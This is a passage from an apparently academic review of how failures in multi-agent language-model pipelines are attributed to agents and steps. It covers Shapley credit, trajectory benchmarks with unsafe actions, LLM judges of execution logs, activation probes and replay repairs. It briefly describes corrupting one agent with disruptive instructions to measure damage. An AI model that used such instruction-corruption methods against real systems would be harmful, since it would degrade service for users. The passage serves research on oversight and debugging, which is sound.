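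In a strict chain of five agents, the arrangement closest to Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, an agent's share of the credit largely failed to match the loss caused by corrupting it. When Jiang and colleagues added disruptive instructions to one agent at a time, almost any agent could ruin the result. The last two agents had small shares because they only assembled and presented the others' work, yet corrupting them caused large losses. The same happened in a workflow where several specialists passed their work to a final formatting agent.

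Jiang and colleagues conclude that a component's contribution to an answer is distinct from its ability to spoil it. This is reasonable, since a component that only passes information along can still lose it. But the distinction limits how the credit shares can be used. Shares that gave the tool executor almost nothing would mislead an airline deciding which component to protect most carefully.

### Contribution and fault

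Dividing blame is harder than dividing credit, partly because a fault can be an omission. One HealthBench item deducted 9 points from answers that did not clearly oppose cannabinoid patches. None of the three agents clearly opposed them, and exact Shapley values assigned −3 to each. Jiang and colleagues' method assigned the whole −9 to the one agent that had mentioned the patches as a last resort, because the other two had said nothing that the method could trace.

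When a run fails, Yang and colleagues look for the first harmful message instead of using Shapley values. They argue that if the final score is 0, the agents' credits must add up to zero, which blurs responsibility and may penalise an agent that was trying to correct another's mistake. But the credits add up to zero only if the system made entirely of baselines also scores 0. If that system scores higher, the credits add up to a negative number, and Shapley values can divide this loss among the agents.

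Suppose the airline compares its failed rebooking with an improved version in which the retriever searches only current documents and the checker consults the fare rules. A run scores 1 if the assistant refuses the change and offers to cancel and rebook. Either improvement alone is enough to score 1, so only the original pair scores 0. Starting from the improved version, restoring the old retriever first leaves the score at 1 because the new checker catches the error, and then restoring the old checker lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, the score falls when the old retriever is restored. Averaged over the two orders, each component's share of the change is −1/2.

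These shares show that either component could have prevented the failure, but not that both are equally at fault. The retriever returned a superseded page, while the checker worked as designed. Further replays would not settle whether the checker should have been designed to do more.

### Finding causes in long trajectories

Researchers can also divide the record of a run into parts, such as a user's message, a stored memory or a tool call with its result, and score each part's influence on a later action. A language model can still read the record when parts are deleted, so every subset can be run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests whether such scores identify the right cause. It contains 1,351 trajectories in which an agent carried out its task, did something unsafe or refused to. Each has one labeled primary cause, and some of the unsafe ones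 also have labels for the steps that led from that cause to the action.

The benchmark compares two simple methods. The incremental method reveals the trajectory one part at a time and measures how much each part raises the probability of the action. Leave-one-out deletes one part and measures how much the probability falls.

| Action to explain | Incremental method ranks the labelled cause first | Leave-one-out ranks it first |
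|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is best in every case. Leave-one-out may do badly on ordinary tasks because later steps often repeat what the user asked for, so deleting the original request changes little. Both methods did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 85.2 per cent of cases when that cause came immediately before the action, but in 36.8 per cent when it came earlier. This is a serious weakness in a method for agentic systems, where errors often surface many steps later.

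Some of the apparent mistakes may be defensible, because language models helped produce the labels and some trajectories have more than one plausible cause. The benchmark does not test Shapley values, which might handle repeated information better. Its scores are also a form of feature attribution, so they do not show what a different retriever or checker would have done.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

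Researchers could test the objection on a pipeline like the rebooking assistant, using a copy of the reservation system. They would grade each run by whether the traveller got the right outcome. Five components have 32 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 640 runs. The researchers would choose at least two baselines in advance, such as a component that does nothing and an older working version, and calculate each component's exact share of the credit under each baseline. They would then improve one component at a time and measure how much the success rate rose on new requests.

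If the shares helped engineers predict which improvements would matter most, Zhu and colleagues' objection would not hold for that kind of system. If the shares predicted this no better than leave-one-out or an engineer's guess, a narrower objection would still hold, that people can calculate Shapley values for a pipeline but learn little from them. Comparing results under the two baselines would show how much the conclusion depends on how a missing component is defined.

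The researchers could test the division of blame by planting a known fault, such as an outdated page in the document collection, and checking whether the negative shares fell on the retriever or spread to components that only passed the error along. They could also apply Jiang and colleagues' method to the same runs. This would allow a comparison with exact shares for dependent agents, which the HealthBench test could not provide.

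## Do execution records explain failures that feature scores miss?

An engineer could also read the execution record of the failed rebooking instead of the scores. It shows the superseded page, the undated note and the final rejection in order. Chaduvula and colleagues, who proposed the nine families of explanation, conclude from their experiments that reading records shows where agentic systems fail, and that methods such as SHAP and LIME cannot do this reliably.

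### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues trained two standalone models to sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. One was a logistic regression that weights words and word pairs, and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP and LIME to find which words influenced the predictions. For example, "software" pushed adverts towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away. To measure stability, they altered the inputs slightly and compared the word rankings before and after. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for the logistic regression and 0.61 for the neural network. These figures compare the two models, not SHAP with LIME, and they don't measure faithfulness, since a method can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

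The second experiment used agents. One, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. Another, built on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 web-research tasks from a benchmark called AssistantBench. A third model, GPT-5, then read the record of each run and judged it against six rubrics:

- *Intent alignment*: the actions fit the user's goal.
- *Plan adherence*: the agent keeps to a coherent plan.
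- *Tool correctness*: tool calls are valid and have valid parameters.
- *Tool choice*: the agent picks the best tool for each subtask.
- *State tracking*: the agent's picture of the situation stays consistent.
- *Error recovery*: the agent notices failures and recovers from them.

The judge flagged a run whenever it found a violation. It did not know whether the benchmark had scored the run as a success.

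In the third experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict from the six flags whether an airline run had succeeded, then applied SHAP to that model. The table gives the airline results, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Rubric | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average size of SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 12 of 19 (63.2%) | 13 of 31 (41.9%) | 0.473 |
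| State tracking | 10 of 19 (52.6%) | 6 of 31 (19.4%) | 0.422 |
| Tool correctness | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 14 of 31 (45.2%) | 0.415 |
| Tool choice | 5 of 19 (26.3%) | 9 of 31 (29.0%) | 0.122 |
| Error recovery | 13 of 19 (68.4%) | 21 of 31 (67.7%) | 0.115 |
| Plan adherence | 4 of 19 (21.1%) | 4 of 31 (12.9%) | 0.090 |

The main result is that the judge flagged state tracking 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. The judge would probably have flagged the rebooking assistant for state tracking too, because its memory store listed the ticket as changeable but the reservation system did not.

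### How strong is the airline result?

Chaduvula and colleagues report that a state-tracking violation reduces the probability of success by 49 per cent in relative terms. Of the 16 flagged runs, 6 succeeded (37.5 per cent), compared with 25 of the 34 others (73.5 per cent). The absolute difference is 36 percentage points.

The number of failures is also uncertain. All the published rates fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's list of runs has 28 and 22. The paper does not explain the difference, which matters in a sample of only 50 runs. With 31 and 19, a chi-square test gives p = 0.014, so a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 70 experiments. If three of the successes were counted as failures instead, p would rise to 0.07 if all three were unflagged, or fall to 0.0003 if all three were flagged.

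State tracking also has the largest gap of the six rubrics, and the largest of six gaps is more likely than a single gap to look large by chance. The simplest correction, multiplying p by six, raises it from 0.014 to 0.09. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives 0.027 before the correction and 0.16 after. The association may well be real, but confirming it would take a larger study. About 50 failed and 50 successful runs would probably be enough if the true rates are close to the published ones.

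Even if the association is real, it would leave much unexplained, because the judge did not flag state tracking in 9 of the 19 failed runs. It found poor error recovery in about two-thirds of both successful and failed runs, and it flagged tool correctness more often in the successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents flagged for tool correctness may have been attempting more complex tool calls. The judge's labels may also be wrong, and the paper does not compare them with human labels.

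The judge may have been able to tell which runs failed even though the benchmark's score was hidden. The record of the rebooking, for example, ends with the reservation system rejecting the change, which shows that the run failed. The judge may look harder for an inconsistency in a failed run, which would strengthen the association.

A flag also correlates with failure but has not been shown to cause it. For example, a complicated request involving several passengers might make an agent lose track of the bookings and also make it fail for other reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics support mainly correlational conclusions. They criticize SHAP for the same limitation, so that criticism is not a reason to prefer the rubrics over SHAP.

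The web results are even weaker, because only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, but 15 flags assigned to runs at random would miss both successes 29 per cent of the time. Chaduvula and colleagues nevertheless describe poor tool choice as a decisive kind of mistake. They also call violations of plan adherence "hard blockers" in web tasks, based on one flagged run.

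### What SHAP had to work with

The experiments do not establish that execution records explain failures that feature scores miss. In the first two, SHAP and LIME explained job adverts, while the judge read agents' logs. Results on job adverts cannot show how well SHAP would diagnose a failed airline booking.

The third experiment applied SHAP to the airline runs, but only after reducing each run to six yes-or-no answers. Those answers omit the order of events, the tool calls and the step at which anything went wrong, so no method could locate a failure from them. The judge had the whole record, so the comparison mostly shows that a summary contains less information than the full record. The judge also produced the answers that SHAP used, so any mistake in them would carry over into the SHAP scores.

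The SHAP ranking also needs care because it puts intent alignment above state tracking, although state tracking separates failures from successes better. In a logistic regression, the average size of a feature's SHAP score depends on its weight and on how much the feature varies between runs. The judge flagged intent alignment in exactly half of the runs, the rate at which a yes-or-no feature varies most. The published figures imply almost equal weights for the two rubrics, about 0.95 and 0.97.

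A more informative test would score the parts of the record itself. *The Why Behind the Action* does this in two stages. It first uses the incremental method to find the parts of a trajectory that most raised the probability of the agent's action. It then scores each sentence in those parts by how far the probability falls when the sentence is removed and how well the sentence on its own supports the action.

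In one case, a family's financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal but recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring message was an earlier one in which the user described buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice. Within that message, the highest-scoring sentence was about the laptop helping the user earn $800. The run contained no error messages or failed calls, so someone looking only for explicit errors would have found nothing.

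The study covers eight trajectories. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for plain leave-one-out. However, the test covers only the choice of sentence within the parts of the record that the first stage had already selected. It also measures agreement with what people found plausible, which may differ from what influenced the model.

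Such scores can therefore pick out earlier events in a trajectory, but not reliably. On the much larger set of runs in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, the better of two simple methods ranked the labelled cause first only about half the time. Neither study compares its scores with a judge's reading of the same records.

### What a judge gains from reading the steps

There is better evidence that execution records reveal faults that the final result does not show. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that always handles requests correctly. He made 300 faulty runs by planting one fault in each copy of a correct run, then tested judges on these and 100 correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. For customers owed a full refund, the amount and the final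 reply are the same as in the correct run.

Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. A language model given only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the faults in each of these four types, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Across all six types, it identified the exact step for 84 per cent of the faults it detected.

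The planted faults were simple, and a checker with eight fixed rules caught every fault in four of the six types without using a language model. Reading the steps did little to help the judge detect invented promises in the reply. It always flagged one of the four promises that Mohammadi used, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged all 100 correct runs.

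Mohammadi recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on correct runs from its flag rate on faulty versions of the same runs. Chaduvula and colleagues could not do this because their failed and successful runs involved different tasks. They compared flag rates between the two groups instead, which is a rougher version of the same idea. By that measure, the error-recovery rubric detected almost nothing.

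### Turning a record into an explanation

A complete log may be too long for anyone but an engineer to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* presents a method that turns a log into a structured report and then into a short narrative for the system's users. It first divides the user's goal into requirements, such as "find out whether the fare can be changed". For each requirement at each step, it records three yes-or-no answers:

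- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Do the agent's own notes or tool inputs support that?
- Do the results returned by tools support it?

A language model proposes the answers and must cite the log entries that support them. Ordinary code then checks the citations and compares the answers. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers are mismatches. For example, an agent that treats a requirement as settled without evidence is "ungrounded", and one that ignores a useful tool result has "missed external evidence".

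In the failed rebooking, the planner's action after step 0 treated the fare question as settled, and the retrieved page supported that action. The report would probably label this "externally grounded", which is not a mismatch. The method compares an agent's behaviour with the evidence in the log and does not check whether that evidence is true. The label would still help the engineer, because it would show that the planner had not invented the $75 fee and that she should look at the document collection.

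The researchers tested the method on 548 runs in which agents answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the runs, a person wrote a reference report directly from the log. The method's reports recovered 82 per cent of the reference entries, compared with 6 per cent when the same language model filled in the whole report in a single attempt. An entry counted as missed if it had even one wrong answer or reference. Under this rule, 74 per cent of the single-attempt reports scored zero.

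People also preferred the resulting narratives. In 80 of 104 comparisons (26 runs on four criteria), narratives from the full method scored higher than explanations from a model that simply read the log. They tied in 23 and scored lower in one. People judged 46 per cent of that model's explanations to be unfaithful to the log.

A language model acting as judge was much more lenient than people. It rated 83 per cent of the simple explanations positively overall, while people rated 22 per cent of them positively. The judge assessed faithfulness better when it could compare each narrative with the structured report. With the report, it caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. These results show why somebody should have checked a sample of GPT-5's labels in the airline study. They do not show that GPT-5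 was too lenient there, because this judge was grading narratives rather than flagging violations.

### What agents say, believe and do

Execution records often include an agent's stated reasons, which may not match what it did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TriEx*, using poker games between language models and programs with fixed strategies. They collected three kinds of evidence for each decision: the reasons the agent gave before acting, its written profile of each opponent, and an outside audit. The audit compared the agent's reasons with its action and with facts about the game, such as the odds of winning the hand.

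Before the *flop* (the first shared cards), most of the stated reasons were consistent with the action and the game. After it, many more were contradictory, implausible or incomplete. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. That is plausible, but the auditing models also agreed less with a rule-based check after the flop, so some of the apparent decline may come from the audit.

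To test more directly whether the agents used the profiles, the researchers raised or lowered one trait in an opponent's profile, such as aggressiveness, kept everything else the same, and reran the decision 50 times for each model and direction. The agents changed their action about a quarter of the time, and 88 to 89 per cent of the changes went in the expected direction. This is causal evidence that the agents used the profiles. It came from changing the agent's input, as many feature-scoring methods do, and could not have come from reading the record.

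The auditing models correctly judged whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated a trait in 94.8 to 99.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Their faithfulness scores, however, had correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 with the rule-based check. The rules covered only the decision, while the models also read the agent's reasons, so the two measured slightly different things. Even so, the results support using simple yes-or-no rubrics, like those in the airline study, rather than numerical ratings of an explanation's quality.

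Most execution records would not support this analysis, because ordinary agents do not write profiles of everyone they deal with. The poker agents did because the researchers designed them to.

### Classifying what agents do

Some tools for reading execution records describe behaviour without trying to explain it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* presents Act-ONOMY, a vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning and retrieving, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The researchers developed it from 565 descriptions of agents in published papers. In one comparison of two agents that repair software, executing made up 29.5 per cent of the labelled behaviour for SWE-Agent and 17.3 per cent for HyperAgent, which had a larger share of reasoning. These profiles show how the agents' behaviour differed, but not why a particular repair failed.

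*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for much larger collections, with millions of steps. It groups similar steps automatically and lets engineers search the full text. The airline could use it to find every run in which the retriever returned the superseded fare rules and count how many ended in a rejected booking. That would show how common the problem was and give the engineer cases to investigate, but she would still have to test whether the page caused the rejections. Taxi currently needs modification to support multi-agent systems.

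### What a fair comparison would require

Both approaches would have to explain the same failures from the same records. For each failed run, a judge reading the log and a scoring method would each rank the steps by how likely they were to have caused the failure. Researchers could count how often each approach put the true cause first. They should also include simple guesses, such as always choosing the first tool result, because a method that cannot beat those has extracted little information from the record.

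To compare the approaches, the researchers need to know the true cause of each failure from a source other than the log. Language models helped to label the runs in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* by reading the records, so a judge that reads records in the same way could score well by repeating the labellers' mistakes. The researchers could avoid this problem by planting faults in successful runs of the rebooking assistant. They could replace the current fare rules with the old ones in some copies, delete a stored date in others, and let each run continue from there. They should also include the original successful runs to measure how often each approach reports a fault that does not exist.

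The two approaches should also have comparable resources. Many scoring methods need the probability that the agent's own model assigns to an action, and companies that sell access to models may not reveal it. A judge that reads the logs can be a different and much stronger model. If GPT-5 read the logs while the scores came from a small open model, the result could reflect the difference between the models rather than between the methods. Using one open model for the agent, the judge and the scores would remove that difference. A second test with a stronger judge would show what engineers could gain in practice.

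For failures that nobody planted, the researchers could test each diagnosis with the method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which changes one step, reruns everything after it and measures the distribution of outcomes. They would also need unaltered reruns from the same step for comparison. If the assistant handles the request correctly in 3 of 20 unaltered reruns, and in 18 of 20 reruns where the current fare rules replace the old page, the old page was very probably a cause.

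The quality of the log should also vary. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) keeps the run and the correct answer fixed while changing how much of the record a model can see. The same design could show how quickly each approach gets worse as information is removed. If the airline's log contained only the text of the retrieved page and not its version or date, a judge could trace the $75 fee to that page but could not tell that the page was out of date.

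## Can a failure be assigned to one agent and one step?

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a multi-agent run to fail. Researchers know the cause when they plant the fault themselves, but for ordinary failures they usually rely on a label that names one agent and one step. An engineer who reads "checker, step 3" knows where to start work. Whether people or models can identify the cause this precisely depends partly on whether each failure has a single responsible step.

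Researchers score attribution methods on *agent accuracy*, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and *step accuracy*, the share in which it identifies the right step. Agent accuracy is usually higher because a run has few agents and many steps, and a method can identify the right agent but the wrong one of that agent's steps.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on general research questions. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps.

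The labels rest on the idea of a *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake by agent i at step t, keep everything before t, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and call the new trajectory τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

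Three experts read the logs instead of rerunning the systems to apply this test. The reading took them 84 hours in total. They divided the runs among themselves and recorded the agent and step responsible for each failure, the reason, and whether they had any doubt. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed those cases until they all agreed. They then checked one another's work.

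Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a language model to do the same job:

- *All at once*: the model reads the complete log and names the agent and step.
- *Step by step*: it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the procedure on that half.

The table gives the 2025 results for GPT-4o when it also had the correct answer to the question.

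| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log helped the model name the agent, but on short runs this method did worse than chance at naming the step. On the longest runs, step accuracy was close to zero with every method. The methods were more useful in aggregate, where all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. That is enough to decide which agent to improve first.

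The low accuracy was partly due to the prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the experts' labelling guidelines, and GPT-4o's all-at-once step accuracy on the long runs rose from 6 to 24 per cent.

### Newer models on the same runs

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with twelve models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The best step accuracy was 52.4 per cent on short runs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3 per cent on long ones, from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 had the best agent accuracy, with 66.7 per cent on short runs and 82.1 per cent on long ones. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, so these figures may understate what the strongest models could do.

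These scores are also imprecise. Zheng and colleagues do not state how many runs they tested, but every percentage in their results is a multiple of 1/63 for short runs and 1/28 for long ones. This suggests they tested 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, and presumably used the rest for training. If so, the best step scores are 33 out of 63 for short runs and 11 out of 28 for long ones, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 40 to 64 per cent and 24 to 58 per cent. In each case the best of the twelve models beat the next by a single run, so its lead is probably partly due to luck.

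The improvement since 2025 is still too large to dismiss. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated how often someone could name the step responsible for a failure without reading the logs. Always naming the first step would be right in 16 per cent of the short runs, and always naming the last step in 12 per cent of the long ones. GPT-4o's original all-at-once results were below both figures, while the best new models are well above them.

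### Reading the answer from a judge's activations

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still contain information about the right one. They gave logs of failed runs to seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and saved each model's activations at the last token of every step. They then trained a probe to tell the labelled step from the others. On a new run, the probe picks the step it scores highest.

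They then tried to get the models to give better answers themselves, using an intervention they call *grafting*:

1. On labelled training runs, find "locator" heads, the attention heads that most often attend to the correct step just before the model answers.
2. Find "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model outputs.
3. On a new run, let the locators vote for the step that each attends to most.
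4. Push the writers' outputs towards the winning step's number.

The last step changes a writer's output z to

z + β (‖z_all‖ / ‖v‖) v,

where v is the direction that raises the score of the chosen number, z_all is the combined output of all the heads in that layer, and β sets the strength of the push.

| Step accuracy across the seven models | Best of three prompts | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
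| Short runs | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Long runs | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

The probe and grafting each had higher step accuracy than the best prompt for every model on both kinds of run. For agent accuracy, the best prompt beat grafting in 3 of the 14 comparisons. The best probe found 30 of the 63 short-run errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra found 33 when asked directly.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the answer but won't say it. The results support a weaker claim, that a classifier trained on labelled runs can extract useful information from the activations. The prompted models had no such training. A probe could improve its score on this benchmark by learning that labels tend to fall on certain agents or near the start of a run, without detecting anything about the failure itself. The study lacks a useful control, a classifier given only each step's position, agent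 and text. The researchers also don't explain how they chose among the probes, two for every layer. If they picked the one that did best on the test runs, its score would be too high.

Grafting has a similar limitation because it pushes the model towards whatever the locators voted for. Better answers therefore mostly show that the vote was more accurate than the model's own choice. Both methods also examine a model that reads the log afterwards, not the agents in the failed run, so they may produce a better judge but can't show what the planner computed when it wrote the note.

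### What a fuller record adds

The logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but leave out much of what it read. In the failed rebooking, such a log would include the planner's note, "changeable, $75 fee", but might not include the retrieved page. Without that page, a reader could not tell whether the planner misread the rules or correctly copied the wrong ones.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When runs, the failure cannot be attributed reliably from outputs alone. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems and recorded the instructions, messages and tool results that went into each step. A judge that could search these records found the right step in 30 per cent of runs and the right agent in 66 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the right step in 17 per cent and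 the right agent in 54 per cent.

Even with the fuller record, early errors remained hard to locate. In the runs from Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52 per cent for errors in the last third of the run and 8 per cent for those in the first third. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps slightly increased the number of correctly identified steps, from 67 to 73 out of 220 (calculated from the published rates).

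These scores measure agreement with expert labels, and the experts did not always agree with each other. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts can settle on a single label through discussion even if the reason they disagreed remains.

### Do the labels have a single right answer?

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long Who&When runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven cases, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53 per cent of the labels they considered certain and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. Both groups are small, and the uncertain runs may have been harder. Still, a judge that disagrees with an uncertain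 label isn't necessarily wrong.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) made disagreement among experts part of their benchmark. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 per cent were marked by all three and 56 per cent by only one. The experts often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

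In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Their own models did much better than chance, though far from perfectly, at ranking the steps that experts marked. But the experts marked different steps, and some of those marks may be mistakes, so they don't prove that every marked step was a cause. In and colleagues did not rerun the systems to check.

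Researchers also use different rules for choosing the responsible step. Applied to the failed rebooking, three published rules can give three answers:

| Rule | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run | Retriever, step 0 | With the current fare rules, the planner would have refused the change |
| Chen and colleagues: the point where failure becomes inevitable, or where a component responsible for catching an error misses it | Checker, step 3 | The checker could still have stopped the change |
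| Naagarajan and Streif: the first database change that puts the goal out of reach or, if there is none, the point where the agent gives up | Tool executor, step 4 | The system rejected the change, so the assistant could still have offered to cancel and rebook |

Even these labels depend on further assumptions. The first applies only if the retriever is logged as an agent. If it is logged as a tool, the blame may fall on the planner for relying on an old page. The second depends on whether the airline expected the checker to consult the fare rules or only to compare the plan with the note.

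Under the third rule, a failed run often has no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed *τ-bench* runs by a small Llama model and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them, or 11 per cent. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible. Such a step appeared in 36 per cent of the failed airline runs and 2 per cent of the retail ones. In the telecom part of *τ²-Bench*, where the agent was GPT-4.1, the figure was 87 per cent. Another definition might find a correctable mistake in many of the runs that stopped early, but under any definition, it would be wrong to assume that every agent fails in the same way.

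### Joint causes and alternative repairs

Labelling the earliest decisive error assumes that correcting it would have made the run succeed. That assumption is false when either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own.

Suppose the rebooking assistant has no checker, and its memory store contains an old note that says "changeable, $75 fee". The planner goes ahead if either the retrieved page or a stored note permits the change, and here the outdated page and the old note both do. The assistant would refuse the change only if the retriever returned the current rules and someone also deleted the note, so neither fault is decisive by itself. An engineer could also have overruled the planner, but its decision was reasonable given its inputs.

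Zhang and colleagues' definition partly hides this problem because it also corrects the actions that follow the correction. If the planner reads the page first and the old note later, then under it, correcting the page also means correcting how the planner uses the note. But this makes the test too lenient. A harmless spelling mistake at step 2 could count as decisive in a run that failed because of a wrong refund at step 30, since the corrected run would also contain the right refund.

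*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning sets of repairs instead of one step. A set belongs in the answer if repairing everything in it saves the run and repairing only part of it does not. In the version without a checker, the answer is one set of two repairs, {page, note}. In the original rebooking, the answer is two sets of one repair each, {retriever} and {checker}, because either repair would have prevented the failed change. Labeling only the retriever would be correct there, but it would leave out a repair that the airline might find easier.

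In 90 simulated workflows with known faults, replaying one repair at a time found none of the joint causes. The proposed method also tests pairs of repairs whose effects meet later in the workflow. It found every correct answer with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for testing every repair and every pair. It also got all 24 cases right in a small trial with language-model agents.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers supplied a correct version of each faulty message, which an engineer investigating a new failure would not have. They also gave the method a map of which messages depended on which others. When they hid 10 per cent of the connections, it found the complete answer in only 55 per cent of cases. The method also does not cover joint causes in which one fault leads to the other. The number of combinations limits it too, because a run with 50 candidate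 steps has 1,225 possible pairs.

### What repairing and replaying a run would establish

Many attribution methods use the idea of a decisive error but do not correct the suspected error to test it. *DoVer* edits the suspected instruction or plan and continues the run. On three sets of research tasks, the edits confirmed 15 to 35 per cent of the suspected causes and refuted 14 to 24 per cent. Most of the other results were inconclusive, often because an agent did not or could not follow the new instruction.

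*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turns this test into a score. A model reads a failed run in a simulated retailer's back office, then names one step and a replacement action. The researchers restore the system to that point, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. The subtraction matters because some agents succeed on another try, and 28 per cent of continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything.

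Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. In one run, nine models rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five without the change. Two other models had the agent look up a missed order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none without the change. Five continuations are too few to be sure the second repair works, but the example shows why a model should not automatically lose marks for choosing a different step.

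A model that matches labels well may be less good at repairs. GPT-6 Astra came eighth when Canale and Soulis scored models by successful repairs, but it would have come first if they had scored them by how often each model chose the step that most others chose.

A successful repair shows that a specific change at a specific point makes a given agent more likely to succeed from there. The repaired step may not be where the problem began, since a late correction can compensate for an early error. A failed repair is weaker evidence, because the replacement step may have been poor or a second fault may have remained.

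Replays also have to reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. In all 24 cases, the restored copies behaved identically to one another, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed that some differed from the original run. They differed from it in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

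Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with 12,326 labels. Its creators made the labels by inserting one error into each run and replaying it. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but the benchmark can't show how well a method handles failures with joint causes.

In the rebooking case, replaying the run with the current fare rules would test only one repair. An engineer could also replay it with a checker that consults those rules, and then with both repairs together. If each repair saved most of the runs by itself, she would have two alternatives. In the version with the old note and no checker, she would instead correct the page and the note, separately and together. If the runs succeeded only when she corrected both, that would be evidence of a joint cause, and she would have to report two faults.

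## Do explanations of the models add up to an explanation of the system?

Replaying a failed run can show which repairs would have prevented its failure, but not how the planner or the checker reached its output. Some researchers expect that an engineer who also had a process-level explanation of each model and a record of every message between the components could explain the system. Others hold that some behaviour belongs only to the system as a whole, so even a complete set of such explanations would miss it.

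### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that a system's behaviour depends on how its components interact. Few people deny this, and the three mismatches Zhu and colleagues describe support it.

In most software, the components, their connections, the starting state, the outside inputs and the random draws together determine every step. The strong claim that nobody could derive the system's behaviour even from the components and their connections together is therefore false for such software, if taken literally. But an engineer who reproduced a failure by rerunning the system under identical conditions would still want to know why it happened.

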